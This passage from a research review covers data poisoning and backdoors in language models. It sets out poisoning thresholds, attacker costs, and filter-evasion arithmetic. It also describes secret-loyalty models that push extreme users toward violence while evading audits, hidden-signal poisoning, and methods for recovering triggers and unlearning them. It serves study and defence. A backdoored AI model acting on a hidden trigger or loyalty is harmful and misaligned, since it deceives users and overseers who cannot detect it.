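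The team fine-tuned two models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, on about 2,400 solved coding tasks plus poisoned examples. On tasks like those in the training data, the finished backdoors worked at least 86% of the time. On unfamiliar code, success depended heavily on the ratio of poisoned to clean examples. At 25%, the three payloads succeeded between 33% and 63% of the time, and at 50%, between 84% and 95%. The team also tested one payload at several lower ratios, and it never worked on unfamiliar code at 10% or below.

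In absolute numbers, about 240 poisoned examples were too few, 600 worked some of the time, and 1,200 worked most of the time. This is similar to the threshold of roughly 1,000 in the *SilentCall* experiments, which also used an agent. But Syros and colleagues never varied the amount of clean data, so we can't tell from their results whether the attack depends on the number of poisoned examples or their share of the dataset. The difference matters a great deal for a contractor who provides a small part of a company's fine-tuning data, and who might easily slip a thousand examples into a large order but not a quarter of the whole dataset.

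Fine-tuning also made the models worse at coding, which might put users off. The smaller model's score on a test of terminal use fell from 31.0% to 24.1%, but twelve steps of reinforcement learning on clean tasks raised it to 35.6%. The backdoor still worked 96.2% of the time. Syros and colleagues argue that such improvements would give people a reason to install the poisoned model. This is less convincing for the larger model, whose score fell from 40.9% to 35.8% and recovered only to 36.5%, although it did beat its original score when tasks that ran out of time were excluded.

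The backdoor worked on unfamiliar code only if the poisoned examples taught the model to mention the trigger in its written reasoning. Otherwise, its success rate fell to 1% or less. A defender who reads the agent's reasoning might therefore notice the attack, at least in models of this size.

The computing cost was low. Planting the backdoor took one data-centre graphics processor, which typically rents for a few dollars an hour, and the repair took four. *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, a demonstration by the security company AISLE, likewise calls making a backdoored model "very simple". AISLE's models correctly fix security flaws in most software, but add an extra, harmless line when the code comes from the Linux kernel. Searching for a strange string would not reveal the trigger, because the trigger is the project itself.

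An attacker who distributes a model may not need poisoned data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes how editing fewer than ten neurons can plant a backdoor in a capable agent. Microsoft also found that frontier AI agents can detect these edits. Ordinary security scanners would not help much because they look for malicious code in a model's files. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) uses the term model poisoning for attacks in which the files contain no such code and the weights themselves make the model behave badly.

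Getting people to use the model is probably the hardest part. A poisoned model affects only people who download or build on it, whereas poisoned web text could reach every developer who uses the same crawl. Developers can also bring poisoned web content into post-training without buying anything. Some record a strong model working on live websites and then train a smaller model on the recordings, so anyone who controls a website the strong model visits can influence what the smaller one learns.

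### Reported cases outside the laboratory

The best-known claim of a real attack on a language model concerns DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025. Banerjee and Aarne, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, state as fact that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator backdoored it by placing text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used for training. They say users could then bypass the model's safety training, and they present the case as proof that such attacks are already happening and that one person can carry them out.

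*Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025) is the first-hand account, so the claim of poisoning comes from the person who planted the text. The claim is plausible because developers train on public code and jailbreak prompts are common online. But DeepSeek has not published its training data, so outsiders can't check whether the text was in it. A successful jailbreak doesn't prove poisoning either, because similar prompts that nobody had planted might also have worked.

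The model may also have found the text while answering, if it had access to web search. The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics* describes a similar case, in which Pliny got Qwen, a model from Alibaba, to produce obscene song lyrics. Some observers called this data poisoning, but Vitaly Simonovich, a researcher at the security company Cato Networks, thought the key phrase had led the model's search tool to a page that Pliny had prepared, which would make it indirect prompt injection. Pliny had not called it poisoning.

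Testing the model without web access would settle which explanation is right. If the phrase still works but similar phrases that never appeared online do not, the model must have learned it in training. Until someone publishes such a test for R1, the episode is better described as an unconfirmed report of a backdoor.

TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* (2026) describes a growing online movement that hopes to make AI models less useful by filling the web, and so their training data, with false or corrupted material. There appears to be no public evidence that the movement has affected any model.

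The movement also needs far more poisoned text than a backdoor attacker does because, as Halder and colleagues found, general damage to a model depends on the share of the data that is bad. To corrupt 0.1% of a dataset of 15 trillion tokens, the movement would have to get about 11 billion words past the filters. It could do more harm on obscure topics, where there is little accurate text to compete with.

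### What an attacker pays for

Writing the poison costs very little. At $10 per million tokens, a language model could write the 250 documents used in the main pretraining experiments for about $4. Even the 500,000 short documents that Hu and colleagues used to plant a working backdoor in an agent would cost about $1,000 to write.

Placing the documents takes more effort than writing them. An attacker needs their own websites, or software that posts on other people's, and has to keep the text online until a crawler visits. For an insider or a contractor, the main downside is the risk of getting caught.

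The attacker also cannot be sure how much of the text a developer will keep. The comments' chances of survival are linked, because a developer might discard all comments or remove near-identical ones with a single rule, which would eliminate nearly all of the poison. If each posted comment instead had an independent 4% chance of survival, 6,300 comments would almost always yield between 220 and 280 poisoned documents. The estimates by Graf and colleagues come from one set of public filters, and commercial developers may use stricter ones.

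The largest uncertainty is whether the model will learn what the attacker wants. Getting an agent to run a command could take anywhere from a few hundred to half a million documents, depending on the trigger and the model. An attacker can rehearse on small open models but can't test the target model until its developer releases it, which may be many months after the text went online. The test then costs almost nothing, because the attacker knows the trigger and only has to type it in. If the attack has failed, the text may still be online when the developer collects data for the next model.

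## Why the training data of a frontier model cannot be fully verified

A developer can inspect all the data it has collected before training starts. Outsiders can get text into a web crawl, which would matter much less if inspection could prove the data safe. Verifying data can mean knowing which data went into the model, where it came from, or that it is harmless. Banerjee and Aarne use the term data auditing for filters that detect poisoned content combined with records of which data a developer used and where it came from. They consider this defence significantly underdeveloped.

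A developer can know exactly which data it used and where it got it, and still train on poison. For example, an attacker can time a Wikipedia edit so that it ends up in one of the site's published copies. A perfect record would correctly give the copy's date and a hash that matches the official file, but the official file itself would contain the poison. For a poisoned comment on a news site, the record would identify the page but probably not the person who wrote the comment.

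It is also hard to judge documents one at a time, because whether a document is dangerous can depend on the rest of the dataset. A single poisoned document usually does nothing, but 250 of them can plant a backdoor. Clarke and colleagues found that a model trained only on poisoned number lists behaved normally, and that the backdoor appeared when they mixed in ordinary lists.

### What developers know and what they publish

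Developers should know which datasets they trained a model on, but they may not know who wrote the documents in them, because much of a large corpus may be second-hand. *Motif 3* (2026), the technical report on a language model of the same name, describes a corpus of about 12.5 trillion tokens. About 70% of it comes from Nemotron, a family of datasets that Nvidia publishes, and some of those datasets draw on Common Crawl. To find out who wrote a particular document, Motif's developers might have to go through Nvidia's records and then Common Crawl's, and they might still find only a web address.

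At about three quarters of a word per token, 12.5 trillion tokens is more than 9 trillion words. Someone who read 250 words a minute without a break would need about 70,000 years to read them, so only software can check them all.

Outsiders know much less about a model's training data than its developers do. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) scored the documentation of 41 models, or groups of related models, against 24 criteria for disclosing how pretraining was done. The average score was 8.9. Thirty-seven gave enough detail about the size of the corpus to satisfy the criterion, but only three did so for its mix of subject areas and two for its mix of languages. The Motif 3 report lists Nemotron datasets, which is more than many developers offer, but it calls the list "not an exhaustive account" of the data.

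Newer models are often less well documented than their predecessors. Islam and Zaman compared 24 releases with earlier versions and found that the score fell in 11 cases and rose in six. For example, the report on the first Llama model named its data sources and the proportion taken from each, but later Llama reports had no equivalent list. A developer with a low score may still have the information, but outsiders can't use it to check the developer's work. The sample leaves out closed models, which include most of the strongest ones.

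### How good a filter has to be

Since nobody can read the whole corpus, developers depend on automatic filters. If an attacker plants $N$ poisoned documents and the model can train on $T$ of them without learning the backdoor, the filter has to catch at least

$$1 - \frac{T}{N}$$

of them. If we treat 100 as harmless, since that many did not reliably plant a backdoor in the pretraining experiments by Souly and colleagues, a filter facing 250 must catch 150 of them, or 60%. That sounds manageable, but the attacker can respond by planting more. The table uses the earlier estimate that 250 documents cost about $4 to write.

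| Poisoned documents planted | Share the filter must catch | Approximate cost of writing them |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 60% | $4 |
| 1,000 | 90% | $17 |
| 2,500 | 96% | $42 |
| 25,000 | 99.6% | $420 |
| 250,000 | 99.96% | $4,200 |

Posting so many documents is harder than writing them, but an attacker who can automate the posting can compensate for a better filter.

These percentages are also slightly too low. A filter that catches each document with a probability of 60% misses 100 out of 250 on average, and more than 100 almost half the time. To miss at most 100 about 97% of the time, it would have to catch each document with a probability of about 66%.

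The formula does not include the size of the corpus. Because the number of planted documents a backdoor needs is nearly constant, a filter for a larger corpus has to be just as good as one for a smaller corpus, and it has more clean text to search through. If a backdoor needed a fixed share of the data instead, $T$ would grow with the corpus, and a filter of the same quality would protect a larger model better.

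A more difficult payload raises $T$, but filtering may still be hard. If 2,500 poisoned documents are harmless and 500,000 plant a working backdoor, roughly as Hu and colleagues found for their agents, a filter must remove 99.5% of the 500,000 to leave a harmless number. Such a large campaign might be easier to notice, though, because a rule that matches one document may match thousands of similar ones.

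The other problem is false alarms. A corpus the size of Motif 3's would contain 10 billion documents if they averaged 1,250 tokens each. A filter with a false alarm rate of 0.1% would flag 10 million clean documents. Developers could discard these with little loss, since they make up only a thousandth of the data and developers already discard far more than that for quality reasons.

Reading 10 million flagged documents at one minute each would take about 167,000 hours, or more than 80 years of full-time work. If the filter caught 150 of 250 poisoned documents, about one flagged document in 67,000 would be poisoned, and a reader would need about 1,100 hours on average to find each one. A developer could therefore remove most of an attacker's documents without learning of the attack, and would have no reason to look for the ones that got through.

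### Poison without a visible sign

Filtering also works only if the poisoned documents contain something the filter can detect. The poisoned documents in most backdoor experiments contain both the trigger and the payload, so a search for either would find them. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026) taught models a secret response to a secret prompt without including that pair of texts in the training data. They did this for a benign purpose, to let a dataset's owner find out whether someone has trained a model on it.

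The method compares gradients in the same way that Zhan and colleagues did to explain how clean training weakens a backdoor. If another text's gradient points in a similar direction to the secret's, training on that text also teaches the model the secret. Bouaziz and colleagues used a trained model to search for such texts, then pretrained new models from scratch on data that contained them.

The new models had 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters, and trained on 5 to 10 billion tokens, of which less than 0.005% were poison. After giving a model the secret prompt, the researchers checked whether each token of the secret response was among the model's 20 most probable next tokens. An unpoisoned model would pass this test for about 0.04% of tokens. When the secret response was five tokens long, the smallest poisoned model passed for 20% of tokens, the middle one for 80% and the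 largest for 100%. Fine-tuning on a billion clean tokens did not change these figures, and scores on ordinary benchmarks barely changed.

Bouaziz and colleagues also kept the amount of poison the same while increasing the 360-million-parameter model's training data from 5 to 10 and then 20 billion tokens. The share of tokens that passed was 25%, 25% and 20%, respectively. They conclude that the attack needs a "critical mass" of poison rather than a critical ratio. The test used a single secret, but it separates the effect of clean data from that of model size in pretraining, which few experiments have done.

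*Winter Soldier* is good evidence that searching for a payload is not enough, but the poison it used would be easy to remove in practice. The texts were mostly gibberish, and a public quality classifier from Nvidia rated every one of them as low quality. The example printed in the paper also repeats short fragments of the secret, so only the complete sequence is missing from the corpus. And placing a token among the 20 most probable is a weaker result than making a model reliably carry out a harmful command.

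Text written by other models can be harder to judge, because it may look normal and still pass on a trait of the model that wrote it. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) took a model that preferred owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too, though someone reading the data would have found only numbers. Developers increasingly train on text written by models, and even a correct record of which model wrote a text doesn't reveal that model's preferences.

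Researchers disagree about how far this effect reaches. Nature Asia's summary of the version published in *Nature* in 2026 notes that the mechanism is unclear and that the traits tested were simple. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that in the open models they tested, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of a LoRA adapter. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a conversation. In one experiment, a model mentioned wolves in 9% of its answers before training. After training, it mentioned them in about 50% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, and in 13% with no system prompt.

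These results make it less likely that such signals would survive in pretraining, which changes all the weights. They are less reassuring about fine-tuning, where adapters are common. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports that data written by one model can pass a preference to an unrelated model, and that filters missed nearly all of the poisoned data even when given a full description of the attack. It also reports that the attack's success depended on the proportion of poisoned examples in the data, not their number. If this holds more widely, adding clean data would at least dilute this kind of poison.

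### What logs and proofs of training can establish

Filters are little help if someone inside the company changes the data after filtering. A cryptographic log can reveal such a change. The developer records a hash of every data file in the log, and each new entry includes a hash of the previous one. If anyone later alters a file or an old entry, the hashes will no longer match, as long as someone else has kept a copy of the latest hash.

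Some developers already publish hashes of their data. *Think Twice* (2026), the technical report on the Metis-1.6 models, describes a pretraining set of about 805 billion tokens, divided into 806 files averaging about a billion tokens each, with hashes that record their provenance. A hash can be used to check whether a file has changed since the hash was computed, but this check would not detect a poisoned document that was already in the file.

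The developers of Metis-1.6 also searched the training data for sequences of 13 tokens or words that matched the tests they planned to use, and removed the overlapping text. This search was practical because they had copies of the tests, but they could not search the same way for poison that nobody had identified.

A log also records only what the developer claims to have used. To check the claim, an auditor has to confirm that training on that data produced the finished weights. In earlier methods, known as proof-of-learning, the developer handed over the data, the settings and copies of the model saved during training so that an auditor could repeat parts of the training. In *Pots*, Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2025) consider this too computationally demanding for large language models and propose a check that needs less computation, called Proof-of-Training-Steps.

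In their method, the trainer performs one training step and reports the batch of data, the settings and the new weights. The auditor starts from the same old weights and repeats the step, but updates only the last layer or last few layers. The step passes if

$$\left\|W_{\text{auditor}} - W_{\text{trainer}}\right\|_2 < \epsilon,$$

where the two $W$s are the updated weights of those layers and $\epsilon$ allows for the small differences that occur between honest runs. If the trainer secretly used different data, the distance should be larger.

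Seddik and colleagues tested this while fine-tuning four models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. Even the fastest check took a third as long as the training step, so checking every step would add at least a third to the computing time. The lowest poison rate they report detecting is about 10% of the examples in a batch. For one model, a Llama with a billion parameters, checking only the last layer detected poison once it made up about 50% of the batch, and detecting lower rates required checking more layers.

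Pretraining attacks can work at poisoning rates far below 10%. The Pythia experiments by Souly and colleagues used batches of 1,024 sequences. An insider who replaced one sequence in each batch of that size would poison about 0.1% of the batch, about a hundredth of the lowest rate detected. The experiments also suggest that spreading the poison out like this would not weaken the attack.

If the check were sensitive enough, its cost would not be a serious problem. The auditor could choose 1% of the steps at random. An insider who had poisoned 250 steps would then have at least one of them checked with a probability of

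$$1-0.99^{250} \approx 92\%,$$

and the checks would add only about 0.3% to the computing time. The main obstacle is detecting a single changed example in a large batch. The method also requires the auditor to have the same hardware as the trainer, and Seddik and colleagues have not tested it on pretraining or on large models.

Proofs of training can expose a dishonest trainer, but even a perfect version would not detect poison that the developer uses unknowingly. If a batch contains a poisoned web page and the trainer reports that batch truthfully, the auditor will reproduce the same weights and the step will pass.

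### When checking the data works better than testing the model

The case for inspecting data is stronger than these limits suggest, because poisoned examples often plainly show behaviour that is hard to detect in the finished model. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* compared inspecting the data with examining the finished model on the same attack. A secret loyalty is a hidden tendency to advance the interests of a particular person or organisation. The attacked models encouraged users who already held extreme views to commit extreme acts, such as political violence, when the act would benefit a certain politician.

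The researchers fine-tuned Qwen-2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, using adapters and about 60,000 synthetic conversations. Some conversations demonstrated the loyalty. In others, the user was not extreme or supported a different politician, and the model refused. In new conversations that met the conditions, each model showed this behaviour about 70% of the time. The models showed it in at most 2.5% of conversations with a user who was not extreme, and at most 1% of those about another politician.

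The loyalty was much harder to teach than a fixed trigger and needed the whole training set. The threshold of 640 to 832 examples reported from the same study is for a simpler backdoor that the researchers trained for comparison. That backdoor made the model respond to a set phrase by declaring its love for the politician.

The researchers then audited the models without looking at their weights. They asked about hidden loyalties directly, wrote the beginning of a confession for the model to continue, and tried three other techniques, with 30 answers for each combination of model, technique and level of knowledge. None of the techniques detected anything when the auditor knew only that models can have secret loyalties, or when the auditor also knew which kind of user would activate the behaviour. When the auditor knew the politician's name but not the kind of user, the best technique succeeded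 17% of the time. An automated auditing agent called Petri did no better than chance at telling the loyal models from ordinary ones until it had both the name and the kind of user.

The researchers mixed the poisoned conversations with different amounts of ordinary chat and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each mixture. They also drew 100 random conversations from each mixture and asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model from Anthropic, to rate from 1 to 5 how concerning each conversation would be as training data. They did not give Haiku a description of the attack.

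| Poison rate | Loyal behaviour when conditions were met | Best audit result with the politician's name | Poisoned conversations among those rated 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 61.5% | 3% | 5 of 7 |
| 6.25% | 64.5% | 3% | 3 of 5 |
| 3.125% | 55.5% | 0% | 1 of 3 |

The monitor had an easier task than the auditors. A poisoned conversation contains both the trigger and the payload, whereas an auditor has to guess the trigger to see the payload. The payload was also openly harmful, so the monitor could identify it as concerning without information about the politician. The audits may also have failed partly because the behaviour was fragile. Even with full information, Petri rarely activated the loyalty in the models trained on these diluted mixtures.

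The samples are small, but they allow a rough estimate of how well this monitor would work elsewhere. If the samples reflected the mixtures, about 22 of the 300 conversations were poisoned, and the monitor gave nine of those its top rating. It gave the same rating to six of the other 278 or so. It therefore caught about 40% of the poisoned conversations and wrongly flagged about 2% of the clean ones.

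Those rates could be enough to catch poisoning in data from a contractor. In a set of 10,000 examples with 1,000 poisoned ones, the monitor would flag about 600, and roughly two thirds of those would be poisoned. One person could read the flagged examples in about ten hours, and the first few would reveal the attack.

Out of 10 billion web documents, the monitor would flag more than 200 million clean ones and about 100 of 250 poisoned ones. The 150 it missed would exceed the number treated as harmless above. Checking a random sample wouldn't help either, since a sample of 100 documents would have about a one in 400,000 chance of including a poisoned one. Computing cost is a lesser difficulty, since running the monitor over 12.5 trillion tokens at $1 per million tokens would cost $12.5 million.

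Defenders also have an advantage in timing. Once a crawler has stored a poisoned page, the attacker can't change the stored copy, but the developer can keep improving the filters until training begins. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a research note on how to stop attackers from planting secret loyalties in very capable future models, suggests letting the defender "move last" and giving it more computing power than the attacker. The timing advantage shrinks if the attacker can practise against the real filters, as an insider might, so Forethought suggests that companies limit who knows how their filters and audits work.

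The note describes three levels of security. Under Plan A, a company makes sure nobody can swap a widely used model for another, audits each model after training, and keeps a tamper-proof record of all its training data. Plan B leaves out the record. Under Plan C, the company only audits its models, so an attacker could replace the model with one they had trained themselves instead of poisoning its data. The author suspected in January 2026 that the leading companies were at Plan C.

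The author nevertheless thinks it more likely than not that Plan A will be in place by the time data poisoning could cause a catastrophe. The author reasons that such attacks become catastrophic only when AI can do expert-level research and engineering, and that by then AI could also help build the tracking systems. If very capable AI arrives within a few years, Plan B is more likely, so the author would put about 55% of additional research effort into Plan B, 40% into Plan A and 5% into Plan C.

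The prediction about tracking is plausible, since hashing hundreds of billions of tokens is already practical. The organisational work is harder. A company would have to record every source of data, including text that models generate during training, and prevent its own staff from bypassing the system. Companies will also have to start recording before the danger is obvious, because they can't reconstruct a reliable record afterwards.

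Complete tracking would prevent secret additions to the training data, but the data would still contain outsiders' poison, correctly labelled. Plan A therefore also relies on filters and audits, and Forethought lists as an open question whether innocent-looking data could plant a sophisticated loyalty that a password activates. A full record would make the audits more useful, because if an audit of the finished model found a possible trigger, the developer could search the stored data for it and trace the documents containing it to their source.

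## Teaching a poisoned model to name its own trigger

A developer who knew a model's trigger could trace the poison, block the trigger in users' prompts, or train the model to ignore it. Guessing the trigger is usually hopeless, but a poisoned model responds reliably to it, so the weights must hold some record of the trigger. Researchers have tried to recover it by asking the model.

### What fine-tuned models can report about themselves

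Betley, Bao and colleagues began this line of research in *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025). They fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour, without describing it, and then asked the models about themselves. A model that had learned to choose risky gambles over safe ones described itself as risk-seeking. Models that had learned to write insecure code, or to get users to say a particular word, could also describe their behaviour to some extent.

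The same team trained models to take risks only when a trigger was present. These models could sometimes identify that they had a backdoor, even with no trigger in the prompt, but by default they could not output the trigger.

Even a model's ability to tell whether it has a backdoor is fragile. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, repeated the test with the 12-billion-parameter version of Google's open model Gemma 3. The model learned the backdoor almost perfectly, but on questions about whether it had one, it did worse than before the fine-tuning. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) calls such untrained self-knowledge unreliable in general.

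The Gemma experiments also suggest why a trigger makes self-description harder. Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model to take risks mostly adds one fixed vector to its internal activations, whatever the prompt. If that vector pushes the model towards risk, it will do so both when the model picks a gamble and when it describes its own attitude to risk. In a backdoored model the push appears only after the trigger, so the model probably has little basis for describing its behaviour when a question leaves the trigger out. There is also little sign of a general ability to introspect. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found that the vectors behind self-descriptions of risk-taking and of insecure code have almost nothing in common.

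### The reversal curse

Naming the trigger is also hard because of a more basic weakness of language models. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) showed that a model trained on "A is B" often can't produce A when given B. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity when given the parent only 33% of the time. For instance, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but couldn't name him when asked who her son is.

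Outsiders don't know what text GPT-4 trained on, so Berglund and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts about invented people, each in 30 wordings. The model could supply the name from the description 96.7% of the time if the description had come first in training, but never if the name had come first. In the second case, it gave the right name no higher probability than a random one. Models easily reverse a fact stated in the prompt, so faulty logic isn't the cause.

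A backdoor is a fact of this one-way kind. The model learns that the payload follows the trigger, but to name the trigger it must work back from the payload. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't train the model to do this, because the loss counts only the response tokens and the trigger is in the prompt. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) tested the effect of leaving out this kind of prediction, using two training methods that normally let a model answer in both directions. The methods reached 86% and 45% accuracy on reversed questions about fictional celebrities, but both fell to zero when the model never had to predict the first item in a fact during training.

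### Reversal training

*Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) confirms that training on facts in both orders largely removes the problem. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on every text twice, once forwards and once with the word order reversed. On an artificial task that linked pairs of code names, models trained normally scored 0% on reversed questions, while models trained with reversal scored 100% if the words within each name stayed in their original order. When those words were reversed too, accuracy was 95.8% for two-word names and only 2.0% for five-word names.

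In experiments with biographies, models given reversal training could identify a person from a full set of details but almost never from a birth date alone, because they had tied the name to all the details together. Models may have similar trouble naming a trigger from a harmful answer, since many different prompts could have led to that answer.

Betley and colleagues used a simpler version for chat models. The developer swaps the prompt and the response in each fine-tuning example, so that the model learns to write the prompt that led to a given response. In a poisoned example, the model has to write the trigger. According to Shen and colleagues, large models such as Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o trained this way could write a prompt containing the trigger when shown a bad response.

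Shen and colleagues then tried reversal training on two smaller models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and it barely helped. Even with 200 guesses per question, the models' best guesses scored 0.042 and 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how closely they matched the trigger. Shen and colleagues attribute this to the models' small size and the greater complexity of the backdoors. But their test was also harder. Betley and colleagues asked their question in the same form as the swapped training examples and included a bad response from which the model could infer the trigger. Shen and colleagues gave no bad response and used a form of question that was not in the models' training. The small models may have learned the trigger but failed to produce it when the question was unfamiliar.

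### Rewarding triggers that work

To make that connection, Shen and colleagues added a stage of reinforcement learning after reversal training. It begins with an "inversion prompt", which explains what a backdoor is, tells the model that it may have one, and describes the bad behaviour. The prompt also includes a request of the kind the attacker targets, such as a harmful question, but without the trigger. The model writes a short analysis and then proposes exactly one trigger. There are 100 such requests for each backdoor, and the model makes eight proposals per request.

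The next step is to try each proposal out. The training program attaches the candidate $s'$ to ten requests from the same pool and gives them to a frozen copy of the poisoned model, and a judge model checks the ten responses $r_1,\dots,r_{10}$ for the payload. The effectiveness reward is the share that show it:

$$R_{\text{ASR}}(s') = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10}\Psi(r_j).$$

The copy has to be frozen because training could change the backdoor under investigation. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that teaching a model to predict its own behaviour also shifts that behaviour.

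Attackers usually keep triggers short, so a second reward favours short candidates. For a candidate of $|s'|$ tokens it is

$$R_{\text{length}}(s') = \begin{cases} 0 & |s'| = 0\\ 1 - 0.025\,(|s'|-1) & 1 \le |s'| \le 20\\ 0.5\,e^{-0.5(|s'|-20)} & |s'| > 20,\end{cases}$$

and the total reward is

$$R(s') = \frac{R_{\text{ASR}}(s') + R_{\text{ASR}}(s')\,R_{\text{length}}(s')}{2}.$$

Because the length reward is multiplied by the effectiveness reward, a short string that never works earns nothing, while a long string that always works still earns at least 0.5. The paper prints three candidates from one training run in which the true trigger was SUDO. The last column gives the number of successes and the length that produce each reward under the formula.

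| Stage of training | Candidate | Reward | Implied successes and length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | "trigger: fake weight loss drug" | 0.090 | 1 in 10, nine tokens |
| Middle | "SUDO politicalcandidateontp" | 0.833 | 9 in 10, seven tokens |
| Late | "SUDO" | 0.975 | 10 in 10, three tokens |

The early candidate just repeats words from the request. Its one success means little, because this model complied with about 14.5% of harmful requests even without a trigger.

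Finally, the rewards change the model through an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares the eight proposals for the same request with one another. Proposal $i$ gets the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_8)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_8)},$$

and training maximises

$$\frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8}\frac{1}{|s'_i|}\sum_{t}\Big(\min\big[\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,0.8,\,1.2)\,A_i\big] - 0.01\,D_{\text{KL}}\Big).$$

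Here $\rho_{i,t}$ is the new probability of the proposal's $t$-th token divided by the old one. The update makes tokens more probable if they come from above-average proposals and less probable if they come from below-average ones. Clipping removes the incentive to change a probability by more than 20% in one update, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ penalises moving far from the model produced by reversal training.

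If all eight proposals score zero, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing, which is normal at the start. If exactly one scores above zero, its advantage is about 2.6 whether its reward was 0.09 or 0.975. A string that scores slightly above zero by luck is then reinforced as strongly as the real trigger would be.

Shen and colleagues dealt with this by keeping a store of good proposals. A proposal enters the store if its reward is above 0.5 and at least 1.5 standard deviations above its group's average. At each step, stored proposals replace 10% of the new ones. Without the store, training on a model with the trigger "ILoveAppleJuice" stalled at a reward of about 0.3. The correct trigger had come up 13 times, but too rarely for the model to learn from it.

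### Results on five backdoors

The team measured success with an awareness score. For each of 100 test requests, the model makes $k$ guesses, and the score is the best overlap between a guess and the true trigger $s$, averaged over the requests:

$$\text{Awareness@}k = \text{average over requests of}\ \max_{i \le k}\frac{|s'_i \cap s|}{|s'_i \cup s|}.$$

The fraction, known as the Jaccard score, is the number of shared elements divided by the number of distinct elements across both strings. Suppose the trigger is "Current year: 2024" and one of the guesses is "Current year: 2023". Counting by words, the two strings share two of four distinct words, so the guess scores 0.5. If the other guesses share nothing with the trigger, the request also scores 0.5.

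"SUDO politicalcandidateontp" also scores 0.5 against SUDO, and it worked nine times out of ten, whereas a guess with the wrong year might not work at all. The score measures similarity of wording, so it should be read alongside the reward.

The five backdoors differed in payload and trigger form. Four were in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and the fifth, which inserts flaws into code, was in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Each fine-tuning set had 10,000 examples, of which 1,000 were poisoned, or 2,000 for the backdoor that escapes a topic restriction. With five guesses per request, no model scored above 0.008 after ordinary fine-tuning or after reversal training. After reinforcement learning, the scores ranged from 0.54 to 1.00. The gibberish backdoor had the lowest score. Its trigger was a run of ten unusual full stops, and the model proposed five of them, which was enough to activate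 the backdoor.

In four of the five cases, the reward stayed near zero and then jumped within a few steps. For SUDO, it reached about 0.8 in roughly the first 20 steps. Shen and colleagues compare this to an "aha" moment in the preprint, but don't mention it in the abstract of the version presented at ICML 2026.

The reward can jump without any sudden change inside the model. Let $p$ be the share of proposals that name the trigger. In a simplified GRPO with a single adjustable weight, large groups, and rewards of either 0 or 1, $p$ grows at a rate proportional to $[p(1-p)]^{3/2}$. At $p = 50\%$ that is about 2,000 times as fast as at $p = 0.16\%$, so the curve looks flat for a long time and then rises steeply, even though the learning rule never changes. This also fits the exception, the code backdoor, where the reward rose gradually because the model kept finding natural phrases that also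 led to flawed code and earned reward from early on.

### Using the recovered trigger

A recovered trigger can be used to train the backdoor away, which is often called unlearning. Shen and colleagues attached the five best candidates from the store to requests and paired these with safe responses. They mixed about 1,000 such examples into the original fine-tuning data and trained the model again. The trigger can also be used to filter prompts. A separate model, GPT-OSS-20B, checks each incoming prompt for the recovered trigger or something close to it in meaning.

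| Payload | Trigger | Attack success before unlearning | After | Filter accuracy | Best rival filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers harmful requests | One word | 79.4% | 4.7% | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| Ignores a topic restriction | Four letter pairs in fixed order | 85.4% | 4.9% | 99.2% | 52.7% |
| Answers harmful requests, learned from harmless examples | Two-word phrase | 67.3% | 5.1% | 91.6% | 50.4% |
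| Produces gibberish | Ten unusual full stops | 100.0% | 4.5% | 89.0% | 92.5% |
| Writes vulnerable code | Statement of the year | 53.6% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 53.5% |

They report that attack success fell by an average of 73.18 percentage points and that the filter was 95.6% accurate on average. Half of the prompts in the filter test contained a trigger, so random guessing would score 50%, and most of the rival filters did no better. The strongest of the three rivals, BEAT, flags inputs that make a model stop refusing harmful requests. It did slightly better than the new filter on two backdoors and failed on the other three.

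Of the three rival unlearning methods, one used the model's guesses from before reinforcement learning and left an average attack success rate of 73%. Another used strings found by GCG, a gradient-based search, and left 66%. The third, BEEAR, works on the model's internal representations and never produces a trigger in words. It left 22% and beat the new method on two backdoors, but it seriously damaged some models. One model's score on XSTest, which checks whether a model wrongly refuses harmless requests, fell from 69.6% to 10.8%, and another's score on a test of general knowledge fell from 39.7% to 11.9%.

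The new method also had side effects. The largest was a 16.4-point drop on XSTest for the model with the two-word trigger, so some of the improvement came with more refusals in general. For this comparison, the team left the poisoned examples in the training data. A developer who knew the trigger could delete them and train again from a clean start, which ought to work better.

### Does the model remember its trigger or search for one?

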